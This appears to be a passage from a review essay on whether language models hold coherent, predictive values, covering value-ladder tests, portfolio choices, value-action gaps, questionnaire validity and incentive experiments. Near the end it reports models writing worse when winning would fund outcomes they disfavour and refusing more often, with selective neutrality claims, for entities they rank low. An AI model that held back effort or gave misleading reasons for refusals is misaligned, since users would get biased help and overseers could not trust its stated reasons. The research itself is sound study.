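By this point the two sides nearly agreed. Consistency rules out random picking, but the critic mainly doubted whether the answers carry over to other settings. Most people could rank fifty film villains by how much they would like to have dinner with them, and the ranking might be perfectly transitive, but it would tell us very little about who they actually eat with. The free-text answers partly meet this objection, because the preferences held when the model didn't have to choose a lettered option. But the model was still only answering questions, such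 as which painting it would save from an imaginary fire.

### Improving one option step by step

Another test of the claim is whether the model's preference order extends to new options. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that utilities can always be fitted to a fixed set of choices, so a good fit proves little. They instead improve an option gradually. If a model prefers A to B, it should still prefer A when A has more of whatever makes it good.

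The researchers began with the outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, which they count as 510, and removed those without a quality that comes in degrees. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote three worse and three better versions of each remaining outcome, making a seven-tier "value ladder" with the original at tier 4. *Incoherent Values?*, a slide presentation from the researchers' lab, MINT, shows one full ladder. In the original outcome, a human is happy for ten minutes. Tier 1 is a faint flicker of contentment, and tier 7 is a happiness more intense than any the person has felt before.

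GPT-5.5 checked 146 ladders, and 100 passed. Each model then compared every tier with the same 30 statements from outside the ladder, 20 times per pair, with each option first in half of the trials. This took about 420,000 answers per model and produced 3,000 curves, each showing how often each of a ladder's seven tiers beat one statement. A curve is strictly monotonic if it never falls from one tier to the next.

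The two curves below, adapted from an example in the paper, show the number of wins out of 20.

| Tier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First curve | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 | Passes |
| Second curve | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 | Fails |

The second curve fails because tier 5 won one time fewer than tier 4, although the curve rises everywhere else. In a real example, GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared the happiness ladder with saving an alligator from death, and its curve failed because it fell twice, from tier 3 to tier 4 and from tier 6 to tier 7.

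On average, only 59.5 per cent of curves passed. The table shows the results for the three sizes of GPT-5.4 and how often each model chose the higher tier when it directly compared two tiers of the same ladder.

| Model | Curves that pass, no reasoning | Curves that pass, with reasoning | Direct comparisons correct (no reasoning; with reasoning) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 95.8%; 98.5% |
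| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 98.4%; 99.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 99.0%; 99.4% |

The models nearly always picked the better tier when the two were offered together (last column), but their choices did not reliably reflect that ranking when each tier was compared with a third option.

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size. This is true within the GPT-5.4 family, where Nano with reasoning beat the full-sized model without it, and Mini did best both with and without reasoning. The evidence from other families is more mixed. Reasoning raised the pass rate slightly for Opus 4.6 (from 76.0 to 80.1 per cent) and Nemotron-3-Super (from 71.9 to 74.0), but lowered it for GLM-4.5 Hybrid (from 79.5 to 70.7). Three sizes from one family are also weak evidence against a trend that Mazeika and colleagues found across 23 models, though they do show that a bigger model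 isn't always more consistent.

### Is the ladder test too strict?

The test is strict, because one small dip in any of a curve's six steps fails the whole curve. The average pass rate of 59.5 per cent sounds much less damning when converted to a rate per step. If the steps were independent, it would mean that about 92 per cent of them went up or stayed level.

Chance can also cause dips. A model whose true win rates matched the first curve would be coherent, but if its 20 answers to each question were independent, it would pass only about 40 per cent of the time. The actual effect of chance was probably smaller, because the researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes repeated answers mostly identical.

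A dip can also occur without a preference cycle. If one tier beats the comparison statement 18 times and the next tier beats it 17 times, the model still prefers both tiers to the statement and has not contradicted itself. A cycle requires the model to prefer the lower tier to the statement, the statement to the higher tier, and the higher tier to the lower one. Counting only the dips that cross 50 per cent would come closer to measuring cycles.

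The test is too lenient in other respects, because a flat curve passes. A model that answered "A" to everything would have a win rate of exactly half at every tier and get a perfect score. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but only 58 per cent of its curves showed a statistically significant rise, the lowest share of any model. Many of its curves were probably flat because it strongly preferred one side whatever the tier. Such choices are coherent, but the ladder is unlikely to reveal an inconsistency when a preference is that strong.

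GLM-4.5 Base, which had no training beyond text prediction, passed only 10.1 per cent of the time. MINT presents this as strong evidence that such models contain many possible characters at once. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers used this model's exact answer probabilities. Exact probabilities rarely tie, so even dips too small to show up in 20 trials count as failures.

Less strict measures show that models do respond to the tiers. On average, the best-fitting curve that never reverses direction explained 93 per cent of the variation in win rates. Knowing the tier significantly improved predictions of a model's choices for 95.1 per cent of ladder-model pairs. Ajayi and colleagues accept this evidence of a trend, but argue that a model with coherent values would also get the order of the steps right.

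Some of the ladders may also be flawed. GPT-5.5 checked, among other things, whether each step changed only the intended quality. Of the original 146 ladders, nine clearly passed, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive, and the researchers kept the inconclusive ones. They also acknowledge that models may see no difference between some adjacent tiers. They infer from the uneven results across topics that incoherence reflects disagreements in the training data, but some categories have few ladders, with one for religion and three for personal freedom. There are also no human scores for comparison, and a person with ordinary values would probably also be inconsistent sometimes when comparing seven grades of happiness.

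The ladder results are compatible with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*. Three outcomes picked at random from 500 are usually far apart in value, whereas adjacent tiers on a ladder are close together by design. Even a rough sense of better and worse is enough to rank an asteroid strike below a kayak. Together, the results suggest that models rank outcomes fairly reliably when the outcomes differ greatly in value, but unreliably when they are close.

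### Coherent about content, swayed by presentation

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* distinguishes two kinds of consistency. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). They had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

After correction for position, all twelve models preferred the portfolio with the higher return and lower risk in every test. When two comparisons implied the result of a third, eleven models gave that result at least 95.7 per cent of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 85.7 per cent of the time. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees.

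They did much worse when only irrelevant features changed. The researchers first offered the same portfolio as both A and B and computed

label score = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

The score is 1 if the model splits its probability evenly between identical portfolios and 0 if it always picks the same letter. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. These low scores are fairly harmless, because the model has to pick one of the portfolios and always picking A is no worse than any other choice.

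The second failure is more serious. The researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. This should not affect the odds between the original two, but it did in every model. If D is the change in the logarithm of those odds, the score is

independence score = 2 / (1 + e^|D|)

A score of 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor of three. A model that had chosen A over B 60 per cent of the time might now choose A either 82 or 33 per cent of the time. Average scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for the small Llama 3.1 model, and both Claude models averaged about 0.5.

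The study concludes that a model's order of preference is fairly stable but its strength of preference is not. An irrelevant third option can change the strength, which is a bigger problem for exchange rates and gaps in Elo ratings than for a claim about order, such as "this model puts honesty above kindness". However, the evidence comes from choices between portfolios, and models may choose more consistently between two numbers than between two moral values.

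### What else could produce an orderly ranking

Suppose a model gives every option a score and always chooses the option with the higher score. Its choices can't form a cycle, because if x scores higher than y, and y scores higher than z, then x must score higher than z. This holds whatever the score measures, whether that is how much the model values the outcome, how pleasant the sentence sounds, or how often people praise such things in the training data. Any of these scores would produce transitive choices and a good fit, and researchers could probably find any of them inside the network.

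A learned sense of what sounds better could also plausibly explain consistent choices, because models have many chances to acquire one. Many are trained on human judgments of which of two answers is better, a task much like the survey. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models get larger, and suggested that overlapping training data is the cause. Absorbing the same common opinions would also make models converge. But common opinion is unlikely to explain everything, since few people would say that one Japanese life is worth ten American ones.

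The ladders can't show whether a model has values. Intense joy sounds better than a flicker of contentment, so a model that judged only how good the words sound would rank the steps of the happiness ladder as well as one that cared about human happiness.

A model could also choose consistently because it is following a stereotype. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians and computed utilities for each. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. So the same model could produce several systematic sets of preferences on request. Its answers when it isn't assigned a role could also come from playing a character, based on a stereotype of how a helpful AI ought to answer.

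One reply is that users interact with the default character, so if it makes the same choices everywhere, it hardly matters whether we call its preferences the model's own. This is a good reply, but consistency within one questionnaire can't show that the character makes the same choices elsewhere.

Researchers can also train a model to make consistent choices. In the portfolio study, they trained a small Llama model towards a chosen level of risk aversion, β, where the value of a portfolio is its expected return minus β times its average squared return. They aimed for 0.0045 and measured 0.00456 on choices that the model had not seen in training. This is strong evidence that the method can recover a preference when there is one. It also shows that training on answers to one kind of question is enough to produce a consistent preference on that kind of question. It does not show whether the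 retrained model would also be more cautious in, say, medical advice.

Consistent choices support the weakest claim drawn from trade-off surveys, that a single model ranks the options in a particular order, provided that the options are well separated and the order holds when the presentation changes. We should also expect roughly consistent choices from a model that has values, so a model that mostly chose in cycles (A over B, B over C, but C over A) would be a poor candidate for having any. A few reversals between nearly equal options are much weaker evidence against values, because people with firm values make them too.

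To find out what the score measures, researchers would have to separate the effect of the outcomes from the effect of the wording. They could describe a good outcome in flat language and a worse one in glowing language, then see which the model chooses. They could also change the number of people affected, say from ten to ten thousand, and keep the rest of the sentence the same. If the model values lives, that change should strongly affect its choices.

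## Do abstract answers match choices in concrete situations?

Language models' answers to general value questions match their choices in concrete situations only weakly, with correlations of about 0.3 in two of the main studies. The match is much closer when a model rates specific replies to a situation and then chooses between those same replies. Most of the mismatch therefore seems to come from moving from general questions to specific situations, and less from moving from ratings to choices.

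Most of the "revealed preferences" in this literature are answers about hypothetical cases. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to earlier work and has models perform the tasks they choose. The studies below only compare one kind of answer with another, so they can show whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, but not whether they match its behaviour.

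### General questions that ask something else

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions and paired each with forced choices in specific cases. They asked every general question in ten paraphrases and measured the gap as

deviation = |share following a principle in specific cases − share endorsing it in general|

The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that endorsed a principle in nine of the ten paraphrases might therefore follow it in only about half of the specific cases. Gu and colleagues conclude that a minor change in the prompt can often reverse a model's choice.

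In some of their pairs, though, the general and specific questions are about different things. One general question is whether people put attractiveness before financial success when choosing a partner. In the specific version, the model takes the role of Peter, who earns $80,000 and has to choose between a very attractive woman and a slightly richer one. A model could believe that most people care more about money and still pick the attractive partner for Peter. Another general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In one specific version, a self-driving car can save five pedestrians by hitting one other person, and in the next it has to hit two. A model that swerves only in the first case may have a limit on how many lives it would sacrifice to save five.

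Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, controlled the subject matter more tightly. Their test, ValueActionLens, combines 12 countries, 11 topics and 56 values from Schwartz's theory. For each of the 7,392 combinations, a model states whether it agrees with the value in that setting. Separately, it chooses between two written actions, one expressing the value and the other rejecting it. The two answers conflicted in 14 to 19 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

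That range makes the models look more alike than they were. Shen and colleagues' main measure, an F1 score, ignores the many cases where a model accepts the value in both its statement and its choice. It was 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.18 for GPT-3.5. Together with the mismatch counts, these scores imply that GPT-3.5 chose the action expressing the value about 97 per cent of the time, whatever it had said before. If its statements and choices had been unrelated but had accepted the value just as often, they would have conflicted in about 22 per cent of cases. They conflicted in 19 per cent. For GPT-4o-mini, chance would have produced conflicts in about 29 per cent of cases, but only 15 per cent conflicted, so its statements predicted its choices to some extent.

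Some of the mismatches are harmless. In one, a model rejected the value "social power" in the context of work in India, then chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. Shen and colleagues see a risk to human autonomy in this, but these are also ordinary parts of a manager's job.

### The same situations, rated, chosen between and answered freely

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, used the same 5,144 situations throughout, taken from four collections: the 3,000 AI dilemmas behind LitmusValues, 1,360 everyday dilemmas, 680 short moral choices and 104 longer cases from *Value Portrait*, by Han, Choi and colleagues (2025). Each situation came with two written replies, except the *Value Portrait* cases, which came with five. The researchers tested 35 configurations, each a downloadable model with fixed settings, of which 20 were instruction-tuned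 and 15 were base models.

| Task | What the model does |
| --- | --- |
| Rating | Judges each written reply alone, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me" |
| Choice | Picks one of two written replies, with each pair shown in both orders |
| Free reply | Writes its own short answer without seeing the options |

To see whether ratings predicted choices, Chetvergov and colleagues scored each choice 1 if the model picked the reply it had rated higher, 0 if it picked the other and 0.5 if the two ratings were tied. They averaged the scores within each collection and then across the four collections, so that the largest didn't dominate. A model choosing at random would average 0.5.

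Ten configurations passed every check. Their scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.86, with a median of 0.728, and Qwen3.6 27B scored highest. Ties pull these scores towards one half. If a third of the pairs were tied, a score of 0.728 would mean that the model picked its higher-rated reply in 84 per cent of the remaining pairs.

Ten of the 35 configurations passed, and missing data explains most of the failures. Eighteen configurations, 14 of them base models, gave too few answers in the required format to produce a score. The other seven that failed scored above chance in all four collections, and apparently fell short because too many of their answers were unusable.

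The median score on the AI dilemmas was about 0.74. Chiu and colleagues had found no such agreement between two models' abstract rankings of values and their choices in the same dilemmas. The models and measures differ, and *Mind the Gap* found that agreement between such rankings also depends on whether models may abstain. Still, the contrast suggests that these dilemmas produce orderly preferences that the abstract questions do not capture.

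### Why Chetvergov and colleagues kept the profiles apart

The researchers also used ValueLlama, the scoring model from Ye and colleagues' free-text method, to turn each set of answers into a ranking of the ten Schwartz values. ValueLlama scored the written replies that a model had favoured in the ratings and choices, and the model's own words in the free replies. As a separate comparison, the researchers used the PVQ, in which models rate short portraits of people.

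| Rankings compared | Configurations | Median rank correlation | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings and choices | 17 | 0.73 | −0.38 to 0.95 |
| Ratings and free replies | 18 | 0.43 | −0.48 to 0.66 |
| Choices and free replies | 23 | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.70 |
| PVQ and free replies | 14 | 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.46 |

Part of the drop from 0.73 to below 0.5 may come from the scoring, even if a model's priorities stayed the same. Ratings and choices concern the same written replies, so if ValueLlama mislabels one of them, the error enters both rankings and tends to raise the correlation between them. Free replies are new text, so their labeling errors are different.

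Chetvergov and colleagues don't average these rankings into one profile, as many studies would, partly because the tasks measure different things. In one situation, GLM-4.7-Flash gave its highest rating to a reply about personal growth and building a support network. When it had to choose between replies, a different one won all eight of its comparisons. When it wrote its own answer, it recommended consulting a divorce lawyer, making a plan and gathering resources. An average would not describe any of these three results and would hide which task produced which value.

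Their other reason is that the free-reply profiles depend on the scorer. ValueLlama found no value in nearly half of the free replies, and no configuration reached the required 80 per cent coverage in all four collections. Four other scoring methods often disagreed with it. ValueLlama ranked universalism ninth of the ten values, but a classifier that checked only whether a value was present in the same extracted statements ranked it first. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore leave open whether there is a shared profile, which seems right because a low correlation between two badly measured rankings is weak evidence that the underlying priorities differ.

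In a further test, which didn't need a scorer, the researchers had each model choose between its own free reply and the written options. On a scale from −1 (always the written reply) to +1 (always its own), the 17 configurations with enough data had a median of 0.79, and all of them chose their own reply more often. In many cases, then, the free reply and the original choice probably differed because the list didn't include the reply the model would have given. But values may not be the only cause of this preference. The free replies had to include a reason, which some of the written options lacked, and a model may favour text in its own style.

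### Why the PVQ and the free replies hardly correlate

The correlation of 0.04 between the PVQ and free replies is less damning than it looks. The researchers expected it, since no portrait in the PVQ corresponds to any of the situations and the two formats have almost nothing in common.

The subject of a situation largely determines which values come up in a reply. Any advice about a burglary, for example, will be about security. Security ranked first in the free replies to the AI dilemmas and the short moral choices, conformity in the everyday dilemmas, and benevolence in the *Value Portrait* cases. The PVQ gives each model only one ranking of values, so it can't match all of these results.

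Two values also account for much of the mismatch. On average, universalism ranked second on the PVQ but ninth in free replies, while conformity ranked ninth on the PVQ but third in free replies. The two average rankings correlate at about 0.15, or about 0.52 without these two values. Leaving out the worst-fitting values always raises a correlation, so the second figure isn't a better estimate, but it shows how much the result depends on a few values. Universalism is also the value whose rank changed so much with the scorer.

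### People have the gap too

Comparing models with people helps show how large a gap we should expect between abstract answers and concrete choices. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin et al., 2026) introduces VALACT-15K, a test built from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. Each of its 15,000 questions offers four actions, written by GPT-4o or Qwen-2.5 to express four different Schwartz values. Ten models answered these questions and the PVQ. Fifty-five people in the United States also completed the PVQ and answered a sample of about 107 scenarios each. The researchers kept the responses of the 47 people who passed the attention checks.

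PVQ scores correlated with scenario choices at 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Huang and colleagues call this a "knowledge-action gap". The difference between the two figures means very little, because each correlation covers only ten values. The 95 per cent interval around 0.41 runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.8. If we accept the PVQ as valid for people despite their correlation of 0.41, a correlation of 0.32 can't on its own show that it is invalid for models.

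The choices of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or above, and the models' average choices correlated at 0.99 with people's. Individual people differed far more, with correlations from −0.79 to 0.98, although some of that spread is sampling error because each person answered few questions.

One likely reason for the uniformity is that some actions were better advice than others. In one question, a separated parent learns that their three-year-old is about to meet the other parent's new partner at a bouncy-castle party. The parent can insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to clarify their agreement, focus on the child's enjoyment, or remind the other parent of the family's traditions. Most people would probably recommend proposing the meeting, however much they cared about tradition or fun, so a choice like this mainly tests whether the respondent can recognise good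 advice.

### Ten models in twelve conflicts

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used questions without fixed options for their main comparison. Their framework, CFProbe, has 1,440 questions across all its conditions. It covers 12 pairs of opposed Schwartz values, such as power and universalism, with three scenarios for each pair. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered these questions and the PVQ. GPT-4o scored how closely each response followed a value, from 1 to 6, and agreed with three human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. The researchers then subtracted averages so that each score measured a value relative to the model's other values.

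| Value | Average shift from the PVQ to the conflicts | Models shifting that way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 |
| Benevolence | +0.64 | 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 |
| Universalism | −0.53 | 8 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 |

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues describe this as a move from abstract ideals to pragmatic priorities. That description fits the shift in universalism, but not the two largest shifts, in tradition and conformity. These two values are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, so it is hard to see why one should be pragmatic and the other an ideal. CFProbe compared both with the same three values (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism), so the choice of comparisons doesn't explain the difference either. There were only three scenarios per pair, so a few in which tradition happened to look attractive could account for much of the difference.

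The shifts were fairly consistent across models. On average, 7.8 of the ten models moved in the majority direction for each value, compared with the 6.2 expected if each had moved at random. Something the models share, whether their training or the facts of the scenarios they were all given, is causing the shifts.

### Replies that people with a value endorse

In most of these studies, a language model decides which value an action or reply expresses. Han, Choi and colleagues instead asked 681 people how similar various replies were to their own thoughts, and compared the ratings with their PVQ scores. For example, a reply counted as a measure of tradition only if people who valued tradition tended to identify with it, with a correlation of at least 0.3. When GPT-4o wrote replies meant to express particular values, only about 11 per cent met this standard. Only about 46 people rated each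 reply, which makes the standard hard for a single reply to meet, so the others weren't necessarily bad, but a reply can also be about tradition without appealing to people who value it.

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) computed how likely each of eight open models was to produce each reply that met the standard. For each model, they ranked the ten values by the average log-probability of the corresponding replies. These rankings correlated with the 40-portrait PVQ at 0.31 on average, ranging from −0.08 to 0.72 across models. The 40- and 21-portrait versions of the PVQ correlated with each other at 0.74.

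Song and colleagues suspect that models give orderly answers to the PVQ because it is obvious which value each portrait is about. The value behind a portrait explained 53 per cent of the variation in a model's answers, compared with 23 per cent expected by chance. It explained no more of the variation in the reply probabilities than expected by chance. When the researchers rewrote the portraits to make the values less obvious, the share explained in the answers fell from 53 to 43 per cent, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.078), and the answers agreed slightly better with the reply probabilities. This gives some support to their explanation, but most of the order remained after the rewriting.

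The reply probabilities are also an imperfect standard. Even in people's ratings of these replies, the value each reply measures explained only 8 per cent of the variation, against 2 per cent by chance. The scoring adds further noise because it doesn't subtract the average for each situation. If the replies measuring security belong to unusual questions, they will all be improbable, and security will rank low for reasons unrelated to the model's priorities. The researchers tried averaging over tokens, but this corrects for long replies, not for unusual questions. They used the replies that the models wrote themselves only to check that the prepared replies were plausible, so the experiment can't show which values the models would express in their own words.

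### Is the survey wrong, or do the facts differ?

These gaps may mean that the survey is invalid, because the model's general answers come from response habits or from recognising the questionnaire. Alternatively, the model may have real priorities but choose differently when the facts differ, as a sensible person would.

Differences between situations could alone produce a large gap between a model's abstract answers and its concrete choices. Let h be a model's general lean towards honesty over kindness, and let s be what a particular situation adds in favour of honesty. The model chooses honesty when h + s is above zero. Suppose h is 0.5 and s varies normally around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The model then chooses honesty in 69 per cent of situations, so its general answer, "honesty", is correct but mispredicts 31 per cent of its choices. Now suppose the researchers collect situations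 that tend to favour kindness, with s averaging −0.7. The same model chooses honesty only 42 per cent of the time, and its ranking of the two values appears to have reversed. A second model with a lean of 1 would choose honesty in 62 per cent of those situations, so it would still appear to favour honesty more than the first.

The two readings therefore predict different results.

| Test | If the survey is invalid | If the facts explain the gap |
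| --- | --- | --- |
| Reword the general question | The general answer often changes | It hardly changes |
| Change a relevant fact in the situation | General answers don't help to predict the new choice | The choice shifts in a sensible direction from the general priority |
| Ask for priorities in the situation itself | The general answers still fail to match | The gap mostly closes |
| Compare two models | The survey doesn't show which one favours a value more | The model with the higher score chooses that value more often |

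The evidence from the first test counts slightly against the survey. Huang and colleagues found that, across five versions of the prompt, PVQ scores varied by 9.3 per cent on average, while scenario choices varied by only 2.5 per cent.

CFProbe bears on the second. In one condition, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues added urgency and high stakes to the same conflicts. Security rose in all ten models, by 0.58 on average, while tradition fell in nine and lost most of its gain over the PVQ. Caring more about security in an emergency is reasonable, but the prompt also banned compromise and demanded a choice between the two values, so the format changed along with the facts. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) has a cleaner design. It adds a few words to a dilemma, for example to stress the benefit of breaking a rule, appeal to emotion or mention a relationship, and leaves the physical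 consequences unchanged. Even here, not every change of answer is a fault, since people often owe more to a friend than to a stranger.

STONIC comes closest to the third test, and its result favours the explanation that abstract answers and concrete choices differ because the facts differ. When models rated the same replies they later chose between, the ratings predicted the choices fairly well. This counts strongly against the idea that models have no stable preferences at all, but it doesn't validate the PVQ, which doesn't ask about particular situations. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to free text. A model first states which of the ten Schwartz values its advice should encourage in a given scenario, then writes the advice. Because the scenario is the same in both steps, different facts can't explain any gap between the stated values and the advice.

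The fourth test matters most for comparing models. The correlations above can't settle it because they compare the ten values within one model, and VALACT-15K wouldn't help much because its models chose so similarly that there were almost no differences for the PVQ to predict. A better test would take models with clearly different PVQ scores for a value such as security, and give them many varied situations in which security conflicts with something else and neither option is obviously better advice. If the models with higher scores chose security more often, the survey would be measuring something real, even if it often mispredicted individual choices.

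## Do survey answers predict what a model does in other tasks?

Survey answers predict some of what a model does in other tasks, but less than you would expect from how consistent the answers are. They closely match the advice the model gives about donations, and match less closely which requests it refuses. Researchers have found little evidence that a model does better work when success would bring about something it prefers.

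### Why this is the hardest test

If a model rates honesty above kindness and then picks the honest reply to the wedding poem, both answers could come from a tendency to choose whatever sounds principled, because both questions are about values. A harder test is whether the model admits a mistake in a coding task, where the prompt doesn't mention honesty and a bias towards one answer letter can't affect the result.

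A valid survey can also fail such a test, because the value it measures may be unable to affect behaviour in the task. A null result is therefore weak evidence against the survey unless the researchers show that something else can change that behaviour.

The survey and the task should also take place in separate conversations, because a model that can still read its survey answers may try to stay consistent with them. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), Kocielnik, Han and colleagues asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions in four specific tasks, such as a risky card game, and then had them do the tasks. In a single conversation, answers and behaviour correlated at 0.40 on average, excluding a test of implicit bias, where the researchers expected and found a negative correlation. In separate conversations, the correlation persisted for honesty and implicit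 bias but fell sharply for sycophancy, the tendency to give in to other people's opinions.

### The human standard

People's survey answers don't predict their behaviour very well either. Kocielnik and colleagues cite human research in which the intention to do a particular thing correlates with doing it at about 0.47, while broad personality traits rarely correlate with a particular behaviour above 0.20. Neither figure is for values, but Schwartz's values are goals that hold across situations, which makes them more like broad traits than intentions. So 0.20 is probably the fairer standard for a value survey.

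A correlation r is easier to picture as a bet on two people. If scores and behaviour both follow a normal distribution, the person with the higher score also shows more of the behaviour with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This is 56 per cent for a correlation of 0.20 and 66 per cent for 0.47, where a coin toss would give 50.

Part of the problem is that one act is a noisy sign of a general disposition. Suppose a score correlates at r with each of n behaviours, and the behaviours correlate at c with one another. The score's correlation with their average is

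r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c)

If a survey correlates with each behaviour at r = 0.20, and the behaviours correlate with each other at c = 0.10, the survey's correlation with their average rises from 0.20 for one behaviour to 0.53 for twenty. A value survey that barely predicts any single task might therefore still predict a model's general behaviour quite well. Most of the studies below test only a few tasks.

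Broad traits predicted behaviour less well in models than in people. In the same three tasks and the same conversation, the models' Big Five scores correlated with behaviour at no more than 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) had already found that models' stable descriptions of their own personality did not consistently predict their behaviour. The comparison with people is loose because the human figures compare different people, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues compared each model with itself under about 54 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt.

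### Offering models what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model writes better when good work would earn an outcome it prefers. They first fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, using the method from *Utility Engineering*. The outcomes were policies or numbers of lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, country or animal species. On average, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fit.

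Most of the preferences made sense, such as more lives over fewer and elephants over cockroaches. Others were troubling, including a strong preference for saving people from sub-Saharan Africa over people from Western Europe.

Each model then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. In the prompt's scenario, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won a competition. The model wrote each piece twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two texts in both orders, without seeing the outcomes, and the majority decided which was better. Ties did not count.

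Zhou and Ackerman also ran other comparisons to check that the models could write better or worse, and that the judges would notice.

| Comparison | Wins for the first | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal to use maximum effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
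| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Preferred outcomes made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while appeals to effort helped in 25. In the main comparison, 54 per cent of the 8,400 pairs were ties. Counting each tie as half a win would lower the win rate from 51.2 per cent to about 50.6.

Appeals to effort also changed the texts themselves, making the failure reports 66 words longer on average and the essays richer in argument. Preferred outcomes had no significant effect on any feature of the texts after correction for the number of features tested. Larger gaps in utility between paired outcomes did not produce larger effects, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

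### What the null result shows

A model may have a preference and still do every task equally well. Good translators take just as much care for clients whose causes don't interest them, and developers train models to do good work for every user.

A reader commenting on *do llms have desires*, a LessWrong forum post about the experiment, raised a version of this objection, suggesting that the models might already have been writing as well as they could. The reply was that preferred outcomes did no better than a standard prompt, but appeals to effort easily beat it, so the models had room to improve. This answers the objection about ability, but it doesn't show that a preference should have made the models write better. Models learn to follow instructions, and an appeal to effort is an instruction about what kind of text to write, while a promised donation includes no such instruction.

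The results for harmful outcomes are more informative. Models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, such as research into bioweapons aimed at ethnic groups, even after the researchers removed refusals. The promised outcome can therefore affect the writing. But these outcomes were much worse than most of the less preferred ones in the main comparison. A ranking doesn't show which outcomes are bad and which are only less good than others. Saving a single cockroach, for example, may rank near the bottom of a model's list even though it isn't objectionable.

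The policies are an exception, since the lowest-ranked ones include mass deportation and a total ban on abortion. In the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gaps, the preferred side won 57.3 per cent of the time. According to the post, this result came entirely from policies, apparently because the writing for the disliked ones was worse. A model might hold back for a cause it opposes without trying harder for one it likes. One group of pairs out of ten is weak evidence for this, but a survey that marked which outcomes a model rejects outright could test it.

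Another commenter suspected that the models could tell the competition was fake. The post's author answered that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion, and that the harmful outcomes had an effect in the same prompts. The post also included no human comparison, so we don't know how much better people would write for a sponsor's promise to save a thousand strangers.

The experiment is good evidence that these utilities did not act as incentives for better writing in the seven models, none of which was among the strongest available. It is much weaker evidence that the preferences affect nothing else. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences are "not necessarily a safety concern", which is reasonable as worded. The post's stronger wording, "likely not a safety concern", is harder to justify, because a preference can do harm by biasing a model's advice even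 if it doesn't make the model try harder.

### Advice, refusals and test scores

In one study, models' donation advice closely matched their stated preferences. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested five unnamed leading models on 72 entities a user might donate to. They asked each model which entity in each pair it preferred and, in separate queries, which one the user should donate to. The two rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98.

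The donation answers matched the preference answers so closely that they probably don't count as a prediction about a different task. A second measure of preferences, a complete ranking of 36 entities, correlated with the first at only 0.91 to 0.92, so the donation question agreed with the preference question better than another preference question did. The donation and preference questions used the same pairs, and the donation prompt described the decision as subjective, which may have led the model to give its own opinion. The result still matters to users, who do ask models for advice on donations.

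Refusals are a better test, because a refusal doesn't answer the preference question. Slama and colleagues repeated the donation questions without the prompting they had used to prevent refusals, and counted how many attempts it took to get an answer. All five models refused more often when the choice involved entities they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models also cited neutrality in 27 to 30 per cent of refusals about their least preferred entities, but in only 1 or 2 per cent of those about their favourites. A user told that the model must stay neutral would not know that its use of this reason varied with its preferences.

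A model may rank a controversial entity low and also have learned to avoid recommending it, so preference may not directly cause the avoidance. Comparing equally controversial entities would help separate the effects of preference and controversy.

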